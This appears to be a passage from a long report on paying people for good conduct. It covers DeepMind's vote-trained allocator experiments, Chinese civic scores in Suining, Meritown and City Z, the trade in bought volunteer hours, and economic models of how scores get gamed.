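An earlier DeepMind experiment gave players more influence over the goal. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained an allocator to win players' votes. Four players received coins each round and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60%. The allocator then paid out the fund. One player in each group always got 10 coins a round, and the other three got 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group.

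Each group played ten rounds under one allocator and ten under another, and then voted on which to have for a final set of paid rounds. If three of the four players voted for an allocator, it had a 75% chance of running those rounds, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The researchers trained the AI on imitation players who also voted, and then tested it on new people against several rivals:

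| Rival allocator | Votes for the AI |
|---|---|
| Equal shares of the fund | 66.2% |
| Players get back what they put in, plus 60% | 60.8% |
| Shares based on the fraction of their own coins that players put in | 54.5% |
| An AI trained on simulated players who only maximise their own earnings | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The AI learned a rule close to the third one in the table, but it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. Both DeepMind allocators therefore learned to withhold money from people who contributed little, although one was trained on votes and the other on earnings. In the most unequal groups, the AI won 47.4% of votes against this rival, which is not reliably different from half.

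The AI trained on purely selfish simulated players did badly when players started with unequal amounts. It paid mostly the three poorer players, so the richer one soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost out. An allocator designed on the textbook assumption that people act only in their own interest can therefore fail even the majority it favours.

The human referees were 61 former players, who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They paid too little to poorer players who had given generously. Players did not know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that they might have preferred the human if they had known. The food-bank volunteers, who did know, had less confidence in an AI judge than in human ones.

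Voting gave players limited control, because they could only choose between two allocators that the researchers had prepared. Their votes depended mostly on how much each allocator had paid them relative to the coins they started with, so an AI trained on votes learns mainly to pay voters well. The researchers warn that such a system could favour a majority at the expense of a minority. They also say that their results do not support "AI government", and that elected people should still decide which policies to adopt.

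The 2022 allocator had no memory of earlier rounds, so its rule was simple enough to draw as a chart, and it could not build up a record of any one player. The later allocator had a memory, but a version that Koster and colleagues trained without one did nearly as well. A town might therefore be able to run an effective scheme without keeping a long file on each resident.

### Later work, with and without people

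Tacchetti and colleagues review two related studies that also tested their allocators on people. In one, researchers started with a random rule and had people vote between two versions of it. They then trained a better rule on simulations of those voters and repeated the process. After about seven cycles, the resulting rule was more popular than strong rules that people had designed. In the other, researchers trained an allocator on simulated players who learned as they played, and it encouraged real people to contribute too.

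A much larger experiment suggests that any single result on sanctions may not carry over to other settings. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay and colleagues, 2025) tested punishment on 7,100 people in 360 versions of a game in which players contribute to a common fund. Whether punishment helped depended on the details of the game, and the effect of one detail could depend on another. For example, punishment became more effective in longer games, but how much more depended on whether players could communicate. DeepMind's players could not, so short exclusions might work better or worse among neighbours who talk to each other.

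Other follow-ups use no human players. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* placed 50 simulated players in networks where each belonged to several overlapping pools. The players tended to copy neighbours who earned more. The AI allocator failed to sustain cooperation in all eight attempts when it trained without guidance, and in all eight when it first imitated equal and proportional sharing. It succeeded in seven of eight when it could also imitate a rule like DeepMind's simple one, which shares more equally as the pool fills.

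The researchers then distilled the trained AI into a new simple rule that took account of how many connections each player had. This rule generalised better than the AI to unfamiliar networks and much longer games. That is another point in favour of simple rules, although nobody has tried this one on people.

Simulated players can also be misleading. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), simulated participants played a well-known game in which people usually cooperate more when they can punish each other. The simulated participants contributed no more after being punished, and 52% of their punishments targeted players who gave at least the average. When the researchers added an instruction meant to make them retaliate against selfish players, they punished more but contributed slightly less often. DeepMind's imitation players did much better, but they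 had learned from hundreds of games in which people played the game they were simulating.

Even good imitations can fail when people start to behave in new ways. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that allocators trained like this may not withstand players who set out to exploit them, and that it may well be possible to train a player who can seriously disrupt one. Most people in DeepMind's experiments played for about half an hour and earned a few pounds, so they had little time or reason to look for weaknesses. Residents who relied on an allocator for part of their income would have much more time and reason to look.

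## Suining and "Meritown": two Chinese civic scores

Residents of some Chinese cities have for years had a *civic score*, a number or grade for their conduct that brings rewards or penalties. These scores are the closest real equivalent to a whole town that pays for good behaviour, although officials run them with very little AI.

### No single national score

*China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a report by the German research institute MERICS, explains that the Chinese authorities concentrated on digital files that show whether people and companies comply with the law, and that an all-encompassing score was never part of the plan. A commentary published by the European University Institute adds that neither the planning document that launched the system nor any other high-level legal text mentions a score. Many people outside China wrongly believe that the government gives every citizen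 one score, which decides what they may and may not do.

"Social credit" is a name for several separate things. Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary of research by the sociologists Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, sorts them into four kinds:

- Blacklists for serious violations of the law, such as refusing to pay wages or debts.
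- A government-run system of financial credit reports.
- Commercial credit scores from technology companies, which use algorithms to predict whether someone is creditworthy.
- Civic scores run by city governments, which collect data on behaviour and combine rewards with punishments.

The blacklists have the harshest effects. *Hobbling Big Brother* (Tsai, Wang and Lin, 2021), a study of a coastal city it calls City Z, reports that blacklisted business owners can't buy airline or high-speed rail tickets, stay in luxury hotels or send their children to private schools. Some districts have had telephone companies change these people's ring tones to "I'm a deadbeat".

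Cities also rate companies. City Z's education bureau checks whether a private training school's taxes match its accounts and whether its foreign teachers have work permits. Inspectors then visit, and the bureau gives the school a grade from AAA to "unqualified". Companies with good grades get faster decisions on loans.

Only the civic scores resemble the imagined town's points, and they are uncommon. According to the Stanford summary, 19 of China's roughly 330 cities have one. Fu and Hou count at least 62 local pilots, but that includes schemes that only keep lists of trustworthy and untrustworthy names. They also report that few residents took part and that many had never heard of the scheme in their own city. According to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, there was no master plan, and vague instructions from above let local authorities do more or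 less as they wished. The best-known warning about civic scores is still one county's scheme from 2010.

### Names in the newspaper

Suining is a county in Jiangsu, a rich province on China's east coast. *Trust is good, control is better* (Knight, 2025), a doctoral thesis on social credit, reports that in 2007 Suining had the third-largest population of the province's 52 county-level areas and the lowest output per person. The county's Communist Party committee partly blamed local people, whom it described in a book as "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious". The party secretary, Wang Tianqi, first disciplined officials, for example by banning drinking at lunchtime, and then turned to the public's morals.

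The county consulted people before it started scoring them. From the summer of 2008, officials carried out door-to-door surveys, held public meetings in five places and collected 5,000 questionnaires. They revised the plan 19 times. Under the final rules, everyone started with 1,000 points and could gain or lose points for 29 specific acts. Each quarter the county would convert the total into a grade, from A for more than 970 points to D for fewer than 600, and officials would consider the grade when they awarded licences, government contracts and welfare. These were some of the deductions:

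| Conduct | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Breaking the one-child policy, counterfeiting, clashing with city enforcement officers | 35 |
| Theft, traffic violations, breaches of family morality | 50 |
| Spreading false information or libel | 100 |

Residents therefore lost as many points for a rumour as for two thefts, and no more for a theft than for running a red light. Any single act in the table would take a resident with 1,000 points out of grade A, but that resident would drop to D only after losing more than 400 points.

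Officials began collecting data in January 2010. They had planned to publish nothing until the end of the quarter, but released early results to get more people to take part. In March the local newspaper, *Suining Today*, printed tables of residents' names, addresses, scores and actions on its front page. The lists, which also went online, covered 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones, including unpaid taxes, loan defaults and the birth of a second child.

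The county was proud of the scheme and gave exclusive interviews to the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a newspaper known for its investigations. The newspaper's scathing report set off a national outcry. Some critics compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that occupying forces had issued during the war with Japan. Others said the county was treating citizens like children by applying the moral rules of a family to government. Zhu Pinwu, who ran the county's credit office, replied that the scores were "scientifically calculated", and the county published a 10,000-word defence. By April its officials had stopped giving interviews.

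Knight found that the county then reformed the scheme, although English-language accounts have said it closed. The county dropped the deductions for a handful of activities but kept the details from the media. Provincial officials later drew on the experience of Suining and other early pilots when they built a system for all of Jiangsu. Knight can't tell whether Suining was a deliberate trial or a local government acting on its own, and points out that small local experiments protect the wider system from blame when one goes wrong.

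The outcry came less than three months after scoring began, too soon to learn whether anyone behaved better. But Suining does provide some evidence about consultation, which may have helped the French fine for late parents succeed. The county consulted thousands of people, yet when reporters arrived, very few residents seemed to have heard of the system. People who answered a questionnaire about which acts should count may not have expected their neighbours to read the resulting scores.

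### Meritown's rulebook

"Meritown" is Liu and Rona-Tas's pseudonym for a northern Chinese city of a million people that officials elsewhere regard as a national model. They studied the rulebook the city adopted in 2019 and 45 other policy documents, and drew on fieldwork in three communities between 2019 and 2022 that included more than 100 interviews. According to the Stanford summary, no other Chinese scheme tracks such a wide range of behaviour.

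Every adult in Meritown starts with 1,000 points, which is a grade A. The system has 389 rules, of which 124 add points and 265 deduct them. The eight grades run from AAA to D. Residents with top grades get perks such as a discount on their heating bills, and the police monitor those with the lowest grades. People can appeal online.

The rewards fall into five groups: donations, volunteering, work for the government, public honours and reporting problems. The penalties cover political and economic offences, disorderly conduct, immorality and defying authority. Some rules are so vague that Liu and Rona-Tas had to put them in a group for unspecified offences.

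Much of Meritown's data comes from bodies that would keep records anyway, such as the traffic police and the banks. For everyday conduct, such as how people dispose of their rubbish, the city relies on reports from the staff of village and neighbourhood committees. These staff decide whether an act enters the record, and they may know the resident personally. The imagined town relies instead on residents' own reports.

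Two-thirds of the offences for which people lose points already break a law or regulation, as do 83% of the 71 offences that the city treats as severe. A severe offence lowers a person's grade immediately. For example, a drunk-driving conviction takes someone from AAA to B.

The remaining third is more troubling, because here the city penalises people for things the law allows. Political offences make up a quarter of the severe group, more than any other type. About two-thirds of them concern petitioning, in which a citizen takes a complaint to the authorities. Petitioning is legal, but local officials often discourage it. The office that runs the score answers to the city's party secretary and mayor, who have an interest in receiving fewer complaints. A town council that wrote its own definition of good conduct would also be tempted to penalise complaints. It might, for instance, deduct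 points for wasting staff time and treat repeated complaints about the council as doing so.

The city also changes the rules to suit its current priorities. During a campaign for civic engagement, it added more rewards for volunteering. During the pandemic, it quickly introduced a 10-point penalty for not wearing a mask and a 100-point reward for helping with disease control. The imagined town's AI does something similar when it raises the rate for hospital lifts, but Meritown's officials have to write each change down as a rule, so residents can at least read it and argue about it.

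### One sum for unlike acts

Every rule adds to or subtracts from the same total, so any good act can make up for any bad one. In the Stanford summary's example, someone loses 50 points for abusing a family member, then wins them back with 300 hours of volunteering. Elsewhere the summary lists a slightly better rate for ordinary residents, 2 points for every 10 hours, which would earn 60 points for 300 hours. A cap on points from volunteering could explain the difference, but so could a mistake. The table converts some of Meritown's rules into hours of volunteering at both rates.

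| Conduct | Points | Hours of volunteering with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 | 50 to 60 |
| Working as a private tutor while teaching at a state school | −20 | 100 to 120 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 | 250 to 300 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 | 250 to 300 |
| Helping with disease control | +100 | 500 to 600 |

Under this scoring system, someone who abuses a relative and then volunteers for five or six hours a week can have a clean score within a year. The head of a failed company, who may have done nothing wrong, can clear their score the same way. A court would ask what each of them intended and who was hurt, but an official who looks only at their scores couldn't tell them apart, or tell either of them from someone who had neither offended nor volunteered.

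The volunteering may do good, but it doesn't help the relative. Publishing the exchange rate between hours and points could also change what the offence means to the person who commits it. A resident of Meritown who knows that 250 hours of volunteering earns 50 points might feel that he has made up for what he did, as the fined parents in Haifa perhaps felt. This is only a guess about Meritown, since the rulebook contains no evidence of how residents think.

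Immediate downgrades for severe offences limit the problem, because they apply even to someone with a very high score. The imagined town could avoid it altogether by paying for each act separately and never keeping a running total. The council could then pay £20 for a lift to hospital without having to judge the driver's overall conduct or decide how many lifts make up for hitting someone, as it would with a running total.

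### Unequal chances to earn points

Most of Meritown's rules apply to everyone, including 81% of the rewards and 67% of the penalties. The rest apply to particular groups, and they do not treat those groups alike. The Stanford summary reports these shares for rural and urban residents:

| | Share of penalties | Share of reward opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| Rural residents | 28% | 6% |
| Urban residents | 12% | 48% |

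These percentages can't refer to all 389 rules, since most rules cover both groups. If they refer only to rules for particular groups, about 24 penalties apply only to rural residents and about 10 only to urban ones, while about 11 rewards are only for urban residents and one or two are only for rural ones. The gap in rewards would then depend on about a dozen rules, but it could still matter a great deal because the rewards open to everyone are mostly small.

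A villager could therefore be as helpful as anyone in the city and still have a lower score. An AI trained to predict good conduct from past scores would probably rate rural people as less helpful, and if it also allocated the rewards, it would give them less money. This would result from which kinds of help the rulebook listed, even if nobody intended it.

Government employees have the most opportunities to gain points and the strictest supervision. They can lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to the public. They also have to earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 volunteering has been the only way to earn them.

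This makes the city's volunteering figures hard to interpret. Volunteering is almost part of the job when a promotion depends on it, so a rise in recorded hours might mean that Meritown's residents had become more willing to help, or only that its officials wanted to be promoted. The rule also gives people with little time a reason to buy hours from someone else.

### Records made to please superiors

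A civic score can influence conduct only if its records bear some relation to what people do. Liu spent years among the officials who produced Meritown's records and found that the relation was often weak. In *Metricocracy*, a talk at Harvard, Liu (2025) said that the authorities wanted more data than the available people could collect, so officials recorded selectively and made things up. Liu calls the fabrication widespread.

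*Governing Everything*, Liu's doctoral dissertation on the same city, reports that state agencies and the bodies that work for them collect data only from specific groups and for selective purposes, and shape it to provide evidence that the government is doing well. Liu compares the result to a zoo, where an official sees a few animals in a controlled setting and may mistake them for life in the wild.

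Low-level officials and residents cooperate to keep up appearances, while admitting in private that the exercise is futile. The score survives because it helps officials compete for promotion. Higher authorities also monitor how well cities do on credit, so city governments have their own reasons to want impressive figures.

This is one researcher's account of one city, and Liu does not estimate what share of the records were false. But it rests on long observation and many interviews, and officials have little reason to invent stories about their own fabrication. It is also the best evidence that the biggest threat to a civic score may come from the people who run it. Much of the discussion about gaming concerns residents who exaggerate their good deeds, but an audit that checked only for this in Meritown would miss the records that staff fabricated because they needed something to file.

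This offers some comfort to people who fear total control, because a system that holds so little information about most people can't influence them much. Liu found that residents constantly challenged the meaning of the scores, and concludes that the scores end up governing the state more than they govern society. But the result is discouraging for someone who wants more help for lonely neighbours, because much of what the city's elaborate system for rewarding good conduct produced was paperwork.

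### Nervous officials in City Z

Meritown was unusually ambitious. City Z, which the central government also chose as a model, scored its residents but did almost nothing with the scores. Tsai and colleagues interviewed 23 people there in the autumn of 2020, including six officials who worked on the scheme and 11 ordinary residents.

The city had rated its citizens since 2018, using 189 indicators. Everyone started with 550 points and could reach 1,000. Anyone above 686 was supposed to get 20% off subway tickets, borrow library books without a deposit and be allowed to pay tuition fees late. Internal data from November 2020 show how 6.9 million adults had scored:

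| Grade | Points | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely excellent | 850–1,000 | 0 |
| Excellent | 750–849 | 462 |
| Good | 650–749 | 6,892,409 |
| Average | 550–649 | 8,242 |
| Poor | 350–549 | 13,448 |
| Bad | below 350 | 3 |

The city rated 99.7% of its adults as good. Nearly everyone had gained at least 100 points, though most residents did not understand the scoring or even know that they had a score. The grades are useless for telling people apart, which seems to have suited the officials. One told Tsai and colleagues that "dividing the people into different levels will definitely cause protests". The researchers suspect that the city rigged the scheme to satisfy its superiors.

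The fear was reasonable. In September 2020 the city of Suzhou introduced a personal score called the Civilization Code and withdrew it three days later, after a public backlash and media criticism. City Z's officials also worried about being punished from above. The central government had ordered a working system by 2020 without defining what it meant by credit. An official in another city asked the researchers whether they could find out, because "I really can't figure it out". Officials made more progress in rating companies than in rating people, since they had inspected businesses for years and could adapt existing rules.

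City Z produced a score for every adult but did not publicise it. According to Tsai and colleagues, the city had given out no rewards or penalties at the time of the interviews. The subway discount was not an incentive, since anyone could get one through the city's phone app. But Tsai and colleagues' account is not entirely consistent, because they also report that the police entered the names of people accused of spreading rumours about the coronavirus, that these people's scores fell sharply, and that office clerks who saw the warning might turn down their applications. The scheme may therefore have already penalised some residents.

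Some of the 189 indicators had little to do with conduct. For example, City Z gave more points to people with more education and higher incomes. One official admitted that the city could not calculate a financial score for farmers who had never borrowed from a bank. By November 2020, 667 government units had uploaded 1.26 billion items to a shared platform. But the courts and the tax office answered to higher levels of government and did not have to share their data, and the police refused to upload information that the statistics bureau needed for the census.

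Six officials in one city can't represent the whole country, and all of this evidence dates from 2020. Still, City Z shows that the prospect of public opposition can limit civic scores independently of their design. Its officials had the indicators, the platform and an order from the central government, but they held back because they expected people to object.

### National rules after 2025

The central government has since narrowed what cities may do. By 2022, according to MERICS, local authorities had ended or limited the pilots that used points to steer behaviour beyond what the law required. In March 2025 the Communist Party's central leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines on improving the social credit system. The guidelines allow local governments and departments to rate individuals if they have the means, and describe the ratings as a reference for rewarding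 trustworthy people. The ratings must not include private information or information unrelated to credit.

The guidelines are stricter about penalties. A measure that takes away someone's rights or adds to their duties must be based on a law or on national or local regulations. People who correct their misconduct can have their records repaired, and officials must then stop publicising the offence. The guidelines also call for an assessment before any new credit policy, to prevent abuse. For farmers, they call for fewer indicators and simpler scoring.

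If a third of the offences in Meritown's rulebook had no basis in law, the city could hardly attach real penalties to them under these rules. Its rewards are easier to defend. The guidelines do not make clear whether an afternoon of volunteering counts as credit information, so a city that wants to reward neighbourly help can argue that it does. The Guangzhou app that pays for visits to old people began more than a year after the guidelines came out, and cities such as Xiamen and Fuzhou run scores that give privileges without taking anything away.

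The guidelines loosen some controls but extend blacklists to the property market, the internet and recruitment. People on a blacklist can lose access to tax breaks, government funds and public-sector jobs. The guidelines also call for credit records on people in sensitive occupations, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and domestic workers. China's rules have therefore moved from scoring general goodness towards recording specific breaches of the law.

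A national law would make the limits more secure, and the guidelines include a commitment to advance one. The law firm CMS describes the draft law as rather general, with aims that include new ways of governing society and a better business environment. *Social Credit System Development Law*, NPC Observer's page tracking the bill, still listed it as not enacted in January 2026.

### Mostly clerks and spreadsheets

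Meritown calculates its civic score by addition, although foreign accounts often present such scores as a product of advanced AI. Someone reports an act, looks up its value and changes a total. The China scholar Rogier Creemers, in a report for the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics, called social credit fairly low-tech. The introduction to *Automating Governance in China* contrasts social credit with government systems that need sophisticated AI and very large training datasets. Some social credit functions depend instead on officials who collect and enter data in the traditional way, with some help from the messaging app Weixin. The main exception is commercial credit scoring, which relies on algorithms.

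These cases therefore provide good evidence about points, penalties and the officials who manage them, but almost none about how people respond to an AI that scores their whole lives. That may change, since the State Council released a plan in 2025 to bring AI gradually into government services. In October 2026 Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate in law at Sichuan University, published a study in the *Journal of Sichuan Normal University* on what would happen if governments combined social ratings with AI. The news agency IANS describes the study's argument in *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026).

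Lin expects benefits from AI, which could help governments notice what people need, anticipate risks and direct public money more efficiently. One example in the study is a platform in Anhui province that combines government databases to find people on low incomes and get welfare to them. Finding people who need help is probably safer than deciding who deserves a reward.

Lin warns of opacity, discrimination and mass surveillance. A rating can affect how people are treated when they seek healthcare, a loan or a place on a government programme, even if it doesn't appear to change their legal rights. With enough digital traces, officials could build a detailed profile of each citizen, and a risk-management tool could become a way to monitor behaviour. Lin calls for transparent procedures, reliable algorithms and clear limits on the power of officials.

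The study also warns that poor data will produce unfair ratings, and the Meritown case strengthens that warning. The city recorded only some groups because it had too few staff to watch everyone. AI could cheaply make up for that shortage, removing one of the things that has kept civic scores weak, but officials would still have the same reasons to produce flattering numbers. And if the city trained the system on its existing records, the AI would learn to recognise whatever officials had chosen to write down, including good deeds that never took place.

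## Bought volunteer hours and other ways to game a civic score

Since at least 2017, sellers in China have offered students false proof of volunteering, both as certificates and as hours in online records. Most of their customers wanted course credits, scholarships or a stronger university application, and none of the press reports describes a resident buying hours to raise a civic score. But a score like Meritown's also converts logged hours into points, so the trade is good evidence that people will fake this proxy once it is worth money.

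### From forged paper to real entries

In July 2017, sellers on Taobao, one of China's largest online marketplaces, charged 10 to 300 yuan ($1.50 to $44.50) for a forged certificate of volunteer work, according to Sixth Tone's *Students Turn to Taobao to Shop for Volunteer Experience* (2017). They used a website that put the customer's details on an authentic-looking document. Some also offered to list invented experience on Volunteer China, a website with ties to the Communist Party. Volunteer China denied that its staff were involved. Taobao acted against the sellers, and a search for the certificates found nothing the day after a Beijing newspaper exposed them.

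Other sites still had sellers. In March 2021, reporters from *China Youth Daily* paid a seller on a second-hand goods site 220 yuan and within two days received a certificate for 70 hours of service at a marathon (article reprinted in *Zhejiang Fazhi Bao*, 2021). One of them then posed as a university teacher and asked the organisers to check the certificate, and the organisers confirmed that they had issued it. Either someone was passing real certificates to the seller or the organisers had checked carelessly.

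National rules on volunteer records had come into force that February. The Ministry of Civil Affairs (2020), in *志愿服务记录与证明出具办法（试行）* ("Measures for recording volunteer service and issuing certificates"), told organisations to log only the time people actually gave. It banned forged records, made certificates checkable online and introduced spot checks. But the penalties are light. Anyone who makes money from the records risks a warning. An organisation that logs hours improperly also gets a warning, and has to suspend its activities only if it misses the deadline for correcting the problem. Forging an organisation's seal can bring up to three years in prison, but people can sell genuine entries without forging a seal.

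By January 2026 students could buy the entries directly. In *学生志愿服务也能走捷径？* ("Can students take shortcuts in volunteering too?"), Qiu (2026) describes joining a chat group of more than 120 people in which a seller charged 7 yuan per volunteer hour. Customers handed over their volunteering-platform passwords, and stand-ins signed in to events for them. The seller said the stand-ins were all five-star volunteers with more than 1,000 hours of their own, and that the purchased hours would appear within three days.

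Looking up a forged certificate exposes it, but a look-up won't catch a stand-in, whose sign-in creates a matching entry in the database. The 2021 rules may therefore have shifted some of the cheating from forged certificates to false database entries. Three newspaper investigations aren't enough to establish that, and Qiu also found certificates still on sale for about 20 yuan.

### What an honest hour costs

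Chinese high-school students have to complete at least 40 hours of volunteering over three years, and some universities require 20 to 50. In *时长不够，AI打卡来凑？* ("Short of hours? Let AI check-ins make up the difference"), Lü (2026) found sellers who charged 8 yuan per volunteer hour. Others sold a canvas bag for 39.80 yuan that counted as three hours of service. Each customer could buy up to 13 bags, for a total of 39 hours, one fewer than the high-school minimum.

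| Reported in | What the buyer got | Price in yuan | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Marathon certificate for 70 hours | 220 | 3.1 |
| January 2026 | One hour, signed in by a stand-in | 7 | 7.0 |
| January 2026 | Package of 50 hours | 350 | 7.0 |
| July 2026 | One hour in the records | 8 | 8.0 |
| July 2026 | Canvas bag that counts as three hours | 39.8 | 13.3 |

Suppose a student values her free time at 15 yuan an hour. Serving 70 hours at the marathon would cost her 1,050 yuan in time, so she saves 830 yuan by buying the certificate for 220. If she cares only about the cost, she will serve honestly only when:

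chance of being caught × penalty > 830 yuan

To deter a buyer, the penalty has to be as bad for her as losing 83,000 yuan if the school catches one buyer in 100, or 8,300 yuan if it catches one in ten. Expulsion might be that bad, but the chance of being caught seems low. Qiu reports that officials rely mainly on tip-offs and usually act after the fact. An employee of one platform said the platform could act on a report only with proof of payment and confirmation that the money went to the head of a volunteer organisation. The buyer is the person most likely to have that proof, but she has a strong reason not to share it.

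The calculation leaves out any benefit the student would get from serving, such as enjoyment or experience, and any shame she would feel about cheating. It also assumes she could find a place to volunteer. The leader of a university volunteers' association told Qiu that places fill as soon as the school posts them, and that students who miss out may buy hours because they worry about their assessment. A commentary by People's Daily Online (2026), *志愿服务可以“刷时长”？荒唐！* ("Padding volunteer hours? Absurd!"), blames this shortage and the habit of judging students by hours alone. Harsher penalties would not lead a student to volunteer more if she has nowhere to do it.

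Residents with a civic score would face similar prices for volunteer hours. At 7 yuan an hour, the 250 to 300 hours of volunteering that make up for abusing a relative in Meritown would cost 1,750 to 2,100 yuan.

### When a score improves behaviour

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a goal. The trade in volunteer hours fits the law well. But the law is too strong if taken literally, because many students who want a good exam mark get it by learning the subject.

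The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in 1991 how a measure can do harm even when nobody cheats. They considered a worker whose employer can measure only some of the worker's tasks. If the employer pays for those tasks, the worker loses money by spending time on the others, and so puts less effort into them. A resident of the imagined town might spend two hours a week driving people to hospital and two hours sitting with a lonely neighbour. If the council pays £20 a lift and nothing for company, she may spend all four hours driving. Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer can sometimes do better by paying a flat wage, provided people do some of each task willingly.

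This shift is easy to mistake for crowding out, in which payment weakens the resident's wish to help, because the lonely neighbour gets fewer visits either way. But she may be as kind as ever and have less time. The council could tell the two apart by checking whether residents with plenty of spare time also visited less.

*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) shows when a scoring rule can get people to do what its designer wants. In the paper's model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort between several actions, and the evaluator sees only measurements that the actions raise, not the actions themselves. In the main example, a student can study, cheat on the test or look up homework answers online, and the teacher sees only a test score and a homework score. Studying raises both scores, but each kind of cheating raises only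 one.

The same reasoning applies to visits in the town. Suppose the council counts logged hours and confirmations from neighbours, and gives one point for each logged hour. The invented figures below show what a resident gets from an hour of effort.

| How the resident spends an hour | Logged hours | Confirmations | Score at 1 point per confirmation | Score at 4.5 points | Score at 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
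| Visiting a neighbour | 1 | 1 | **2** | **5.5** | **11** |
| Faking log entries | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pestering neighbours to confirm visits | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 12 |

Faking log entries earns the most points when a confirmation is worth one point, and pestering people for confirmations earns the most when it is worth ten. Visiting earns the most only if a confirmation is worth between four and five times as much as a logged hour, so the council would have to choose the weights carefully.

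Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a designer can find weights that encourage the desired actions unless people can get better measurements by putting the same effort into other actions. At the rates in the table, a resident would need 12 minutes to fake the log entry for a one-hour visit and 50 minutes to fake the confirmation. That is slightly longer than the visit, so suitable weights exist. If she could also fake confirmations at five an hour, the two together would take only 24 minutes, and no weights would make visiting the best choice. A more complicated formula would not help, because Kleinberg and Raghavan also show that when no weighted sum works, neither does any other rule that never marks people down for better measurements.

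Their model assumes that people care only about their score and are all equally able to cheat. According to *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026), later researchers found that more complicated rules can do better than weighted sums when people differ in what their effort achieves. Others found that an evaluator can encourage a wider range of good behaviour when real improvement carries over to the next round and gaming does not. This second finding is more helpful to a maths teacher than to the town, because a student who has learned algebra still knows it next year, while a neighbour who had company last month needs it again this month. Bought hours also stay in the town's records as long as honest ones.

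High schools use a pass-or-fail rule for volunteering rather than a weighted sum, and a student needs 40 hours to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to such rules, with people putting in enough effort to be reasonably likely to pass. One seller in Qiu's report recommended buying at least 50 hours to meet the 40-hour requirement, which gives the buyer a similar safety margin.

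The town could try to prevent gaming by keeping its weights secret. Kleinberg and Raghavan think this seldom works for long, because people can infer the rules from the decisions they see, and those with inside knowledge gain an advantage.

### Buying points within the rules

Some civic scores let people buy points openly. *The complex reality of China's social credit system* describes Gan's visit to Jiakuang Majia, a village near the city of Rongcheng in eastern China, where Yang Qiuyun records with pen and paper what her neighbours do for the community. One villager earned 2 points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop, and another earned 30 for donating a television screen worth 3,000 yuan. Villagers with high scores get more rice, cooking oil and cash.

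At the rate for the hoop, 30 points would take 120 hours of work, so the donor paid 25 yuan for each hour of work he avoided. Anyone who earns more than that per hour would do better to donate than to help in person. He did nothing dishonest, and the village may have wanted a screen for its meeting room. But the score now measures wealth as well as helpfulness, and someone who reads only the total can't tell how much of each it reflects. Two other villagers each got 10 points, the equivalent of 40 hours of work, for having a son in the army in Tibet.

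Other cities limit how many points a donation can earn. Chen and Grossklags (2025), in *Algorithmic regulation at the city level in China*, report that Yiwu gives no points for donations below 3,000 yuan, two points for donations up to 10,000, and three points above that. A millionaire therefore gets only one point more from a single donation than someone who gives 3,000 yuan, but the minimum excludes people who can't afford that much. Changde gives 20 points for donating to charity and deducts 30 for breaking a public smoking ban, so a donation cancels two-thirds of that penalty.

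People can also raise their scores by choosing whatever takes the least effort. Coda Story reports that soon after Chinese technology companies launched their commercial credit scores, online tutorials appeared that promised to raise them with minimal effort. Organisations have made this easier by counting pleasant or trivial activities as volunteer service. In a notice dated 19 June 2026, China's internet regulator and the Communist Party's Central Social Work Department listed activities that sellers had wrongly advertised as earning volunteer hours, including study tours, online quizzes and buying farm produce. A student who answers a quiz may believe that it counts because the organisation told her so.

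### Scorekeepers who sell, and cities with scores of their own

The people who keep the records can cheat on a larger scale than students can. Lü reports that a volunteer information centre in Liaoning province sold a "star volunteer" kit for 68 yuan that included a false certificate of hours. Officials blacklisted those responsible. In Beijing, two organisations charged people for craft sessions and logged the time as volunteering. Qiu found that companies, and on some platforms individuals, can post activities and award hours if a local body agrees and the platform approves.

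Selling hours brings in money, but officials can also inflate records because their superiors judge them by the results, as Liu found in Meritown. Cities have a similar incentive, because China also gives them credit scores. Chen and Grossklags explain that the National Center for Public Credit Information scores every city out of 100 and ranks them monthly. It publishes only the top 20 of 36 major cities and the top 50 of 261 others. Chen and Grossklags found no clear rewards or penalties, but think officials' careers and budgets may depend on the scores.

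The scoring rules, *城市信用监测预警指标（2024年版）* (2024) ("City credit monitoring and early-warning indicators"), give many points for paperwork. These are some of the ways in which a city can earn them:

| What the city does | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Reposts five central policy documents on a government website | 2.5 |
| Puts the same five documents into practice | 2.5 |
| Holds at least 120 events a year to promote honesty (60 for county-level cities) | 2 |
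| Makes sure that public bodies and state-owned firms repay all undisputed debts to private and small firms | 3 |

Reposting five documents takes an afternoon and earns a city nearly as much as repaying all its overdue bills, which could cost millions. A larger city can reach 120 events by holding one every three days, even if no one comes. If officials respond like the worker in Holmström and Milgrom's model, they will do the easy tasks first.

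Some of the other indicators are hard to interpret. For example, a city gets up to three points for having few newly blacklisted companies. It can earn them because its businesses are honest, or because its agencies are slow to add dishonest ones to the list.

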